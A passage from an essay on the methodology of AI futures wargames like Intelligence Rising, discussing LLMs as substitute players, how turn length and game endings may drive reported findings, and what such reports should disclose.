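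Some models don't follow the game well enough for their choices to be informative. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, it recalled the rules of the race correctly 97 per cent of the time but could work out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Today's leading models should do much better, but it is still worth checking that they can follow the game, because a model that loses track of the turn number can't respond sensibly as the last turn approaches.

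The wording of the instructions can also affect a model's choices. When Pham and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the background story affected a model's choices if P meant safe but not if Q did. They treat this result as tentative, partly because the model had failed a test of whether it understood the game. A designer who uses models to compare two endings should still keep the instructions the same except for the number of turns, then repeat the comparison with different wording.

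A model can also be a poor substitute for a particular government. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia in an Arctic crisis against 15 military representatives of NATO countries. Experts on Russia found its moves coherent, but more logical and measured than those of the real leadership. It never made a direct nuclear threat. Wolfe attributes this partly to instructions that penalised escalation. Payne's models, with different instructions, often used nuclear weapons, so a designer can't assume that models are generally too calm or too violent. Some human players in Wolfe's game also said that the model's fast replies kept them under constant pressure, so using a model to fill an empty seat can change the pace for everyone else.

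Models are most useful for finding settings worth testing with people. If moving the end of the game changes the behaviour of several different models, the designer has a good reason to try the same change with human groups. People might still react to a change that has no effect on the models, especially if they want an exciting finish.

### Four findings from Intelligence Rising

A reader who can't rerun the game can still consider whether the time settings alone could have produced each finding in the report. The table below grades each finding by how much of it the rules or the timetable could explain. "High" means they could produce most of it, almost regardless of what the players wanted, "medium" means they could plausibly produce part of it, and "low" means they explain little. A finding graded high may still be true of the real world, but the game is weak evidence for it.

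| Finding | Exposure to turn length | Exposure to the ending |
|---|---|---|
| Several teams reach radically transformative AI together | High | High |
| The team in second place attacks late in the game | Medium | High |
| Treaties made late in the game fail | Medium | High |
| Global stability falls | High | Low |

Of the results, the simultaneous arrivals are the most likely to have come from the clock. A two-year turn hides any lead shorter than two years, and the technology tree brings several teams to the top level near the end of the session. The clock would be a less likely explanation if teams still tied when the facilitator recorded the month each one finished.

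The late attacks seem more realistic, because teams would still fear permanent domination by a rival if the game had more turns. They would also still be alarmed by a leading company's neglect of safety, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues say sometimes prompts an attack. But the race and the session usually finish together, so the grade for the ending stays high. Turn length also has some effect, because an attack works faster than a treaty and a team that learns of a rival's progress may have only one turn to respond.

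The ending affects late treaties in two ways, because the talks run out of time and nobody can punish a team that cheats on the last turn. The facilitator's secret question about whether each team will comply may also encourage cheating, since players who hadn't thought of it learn that it is an option. The finding would be much stronger if treaties signed on turn two broke down as often as those signed on the last turn.

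Most of the fall in global stability comes by turn four. A six-turn game still has two turns left at that point, so the approaching end can explain little of the fall. Turn length could explain much more. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to unaddressed harms from AI and to hostile moves between the United States and China. The designers listed possible harms in advance, and new AI products trigger them. Suppose each two-year turn brings three new harms and a government can deal with two. One more harm goes unsolved every turn, and stability falls. With two actions a year instead of two per turn, the government could deal with all three. The decline might therefore depend on how many actions the designers allow per year, a number that nobody has measured for real governments.

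### What a report should disclose

Wolfe's report gives conflicting figures for how much time its game covered. In the main text, the five turns cover about 24 hours of crisis in total, but in an appendix each turn covers about 24 hours, which would make five days. The NATO team had 30 minutes per turn to reach a majority decision, and could take no joint action if it failed. Those 30 minutes represented either about five hours of diplomacy or about a full day, and a reader can't judge whether the alliance would really be too slow without knowing which figure is right.

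A report on an AI futures game should state:

- how much game time each turn covered, including any turn that the facilitator split, merged or skipped
- how many minutes each turn took, and how many of those the players had for discussion
- the opening and closing dates in the game, and the number of turns planned and played
- what stopped the game, and when the players learned what would stop it
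- who or what set the pace of AI progress, and when the main advances would have come if the players had done nothing unusual
- how many actions each team had per turn, and how much one action could achieve
- the turn, game date and real time of each major event, and whether players, dice, an inject or the narrator caused it
- how many sessions took place, how many of them someone documented, and what changed between them.

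Most of this fits on one page. Smith and colleagues give the length of the session, the number of turns, the week between them and how far ahead the scenario is set. They also give each group's professional background and mention in a footnote that they changed the scenario slightly between runs. A log of when each event happened takes more work, and someone has to start it before the first turn.
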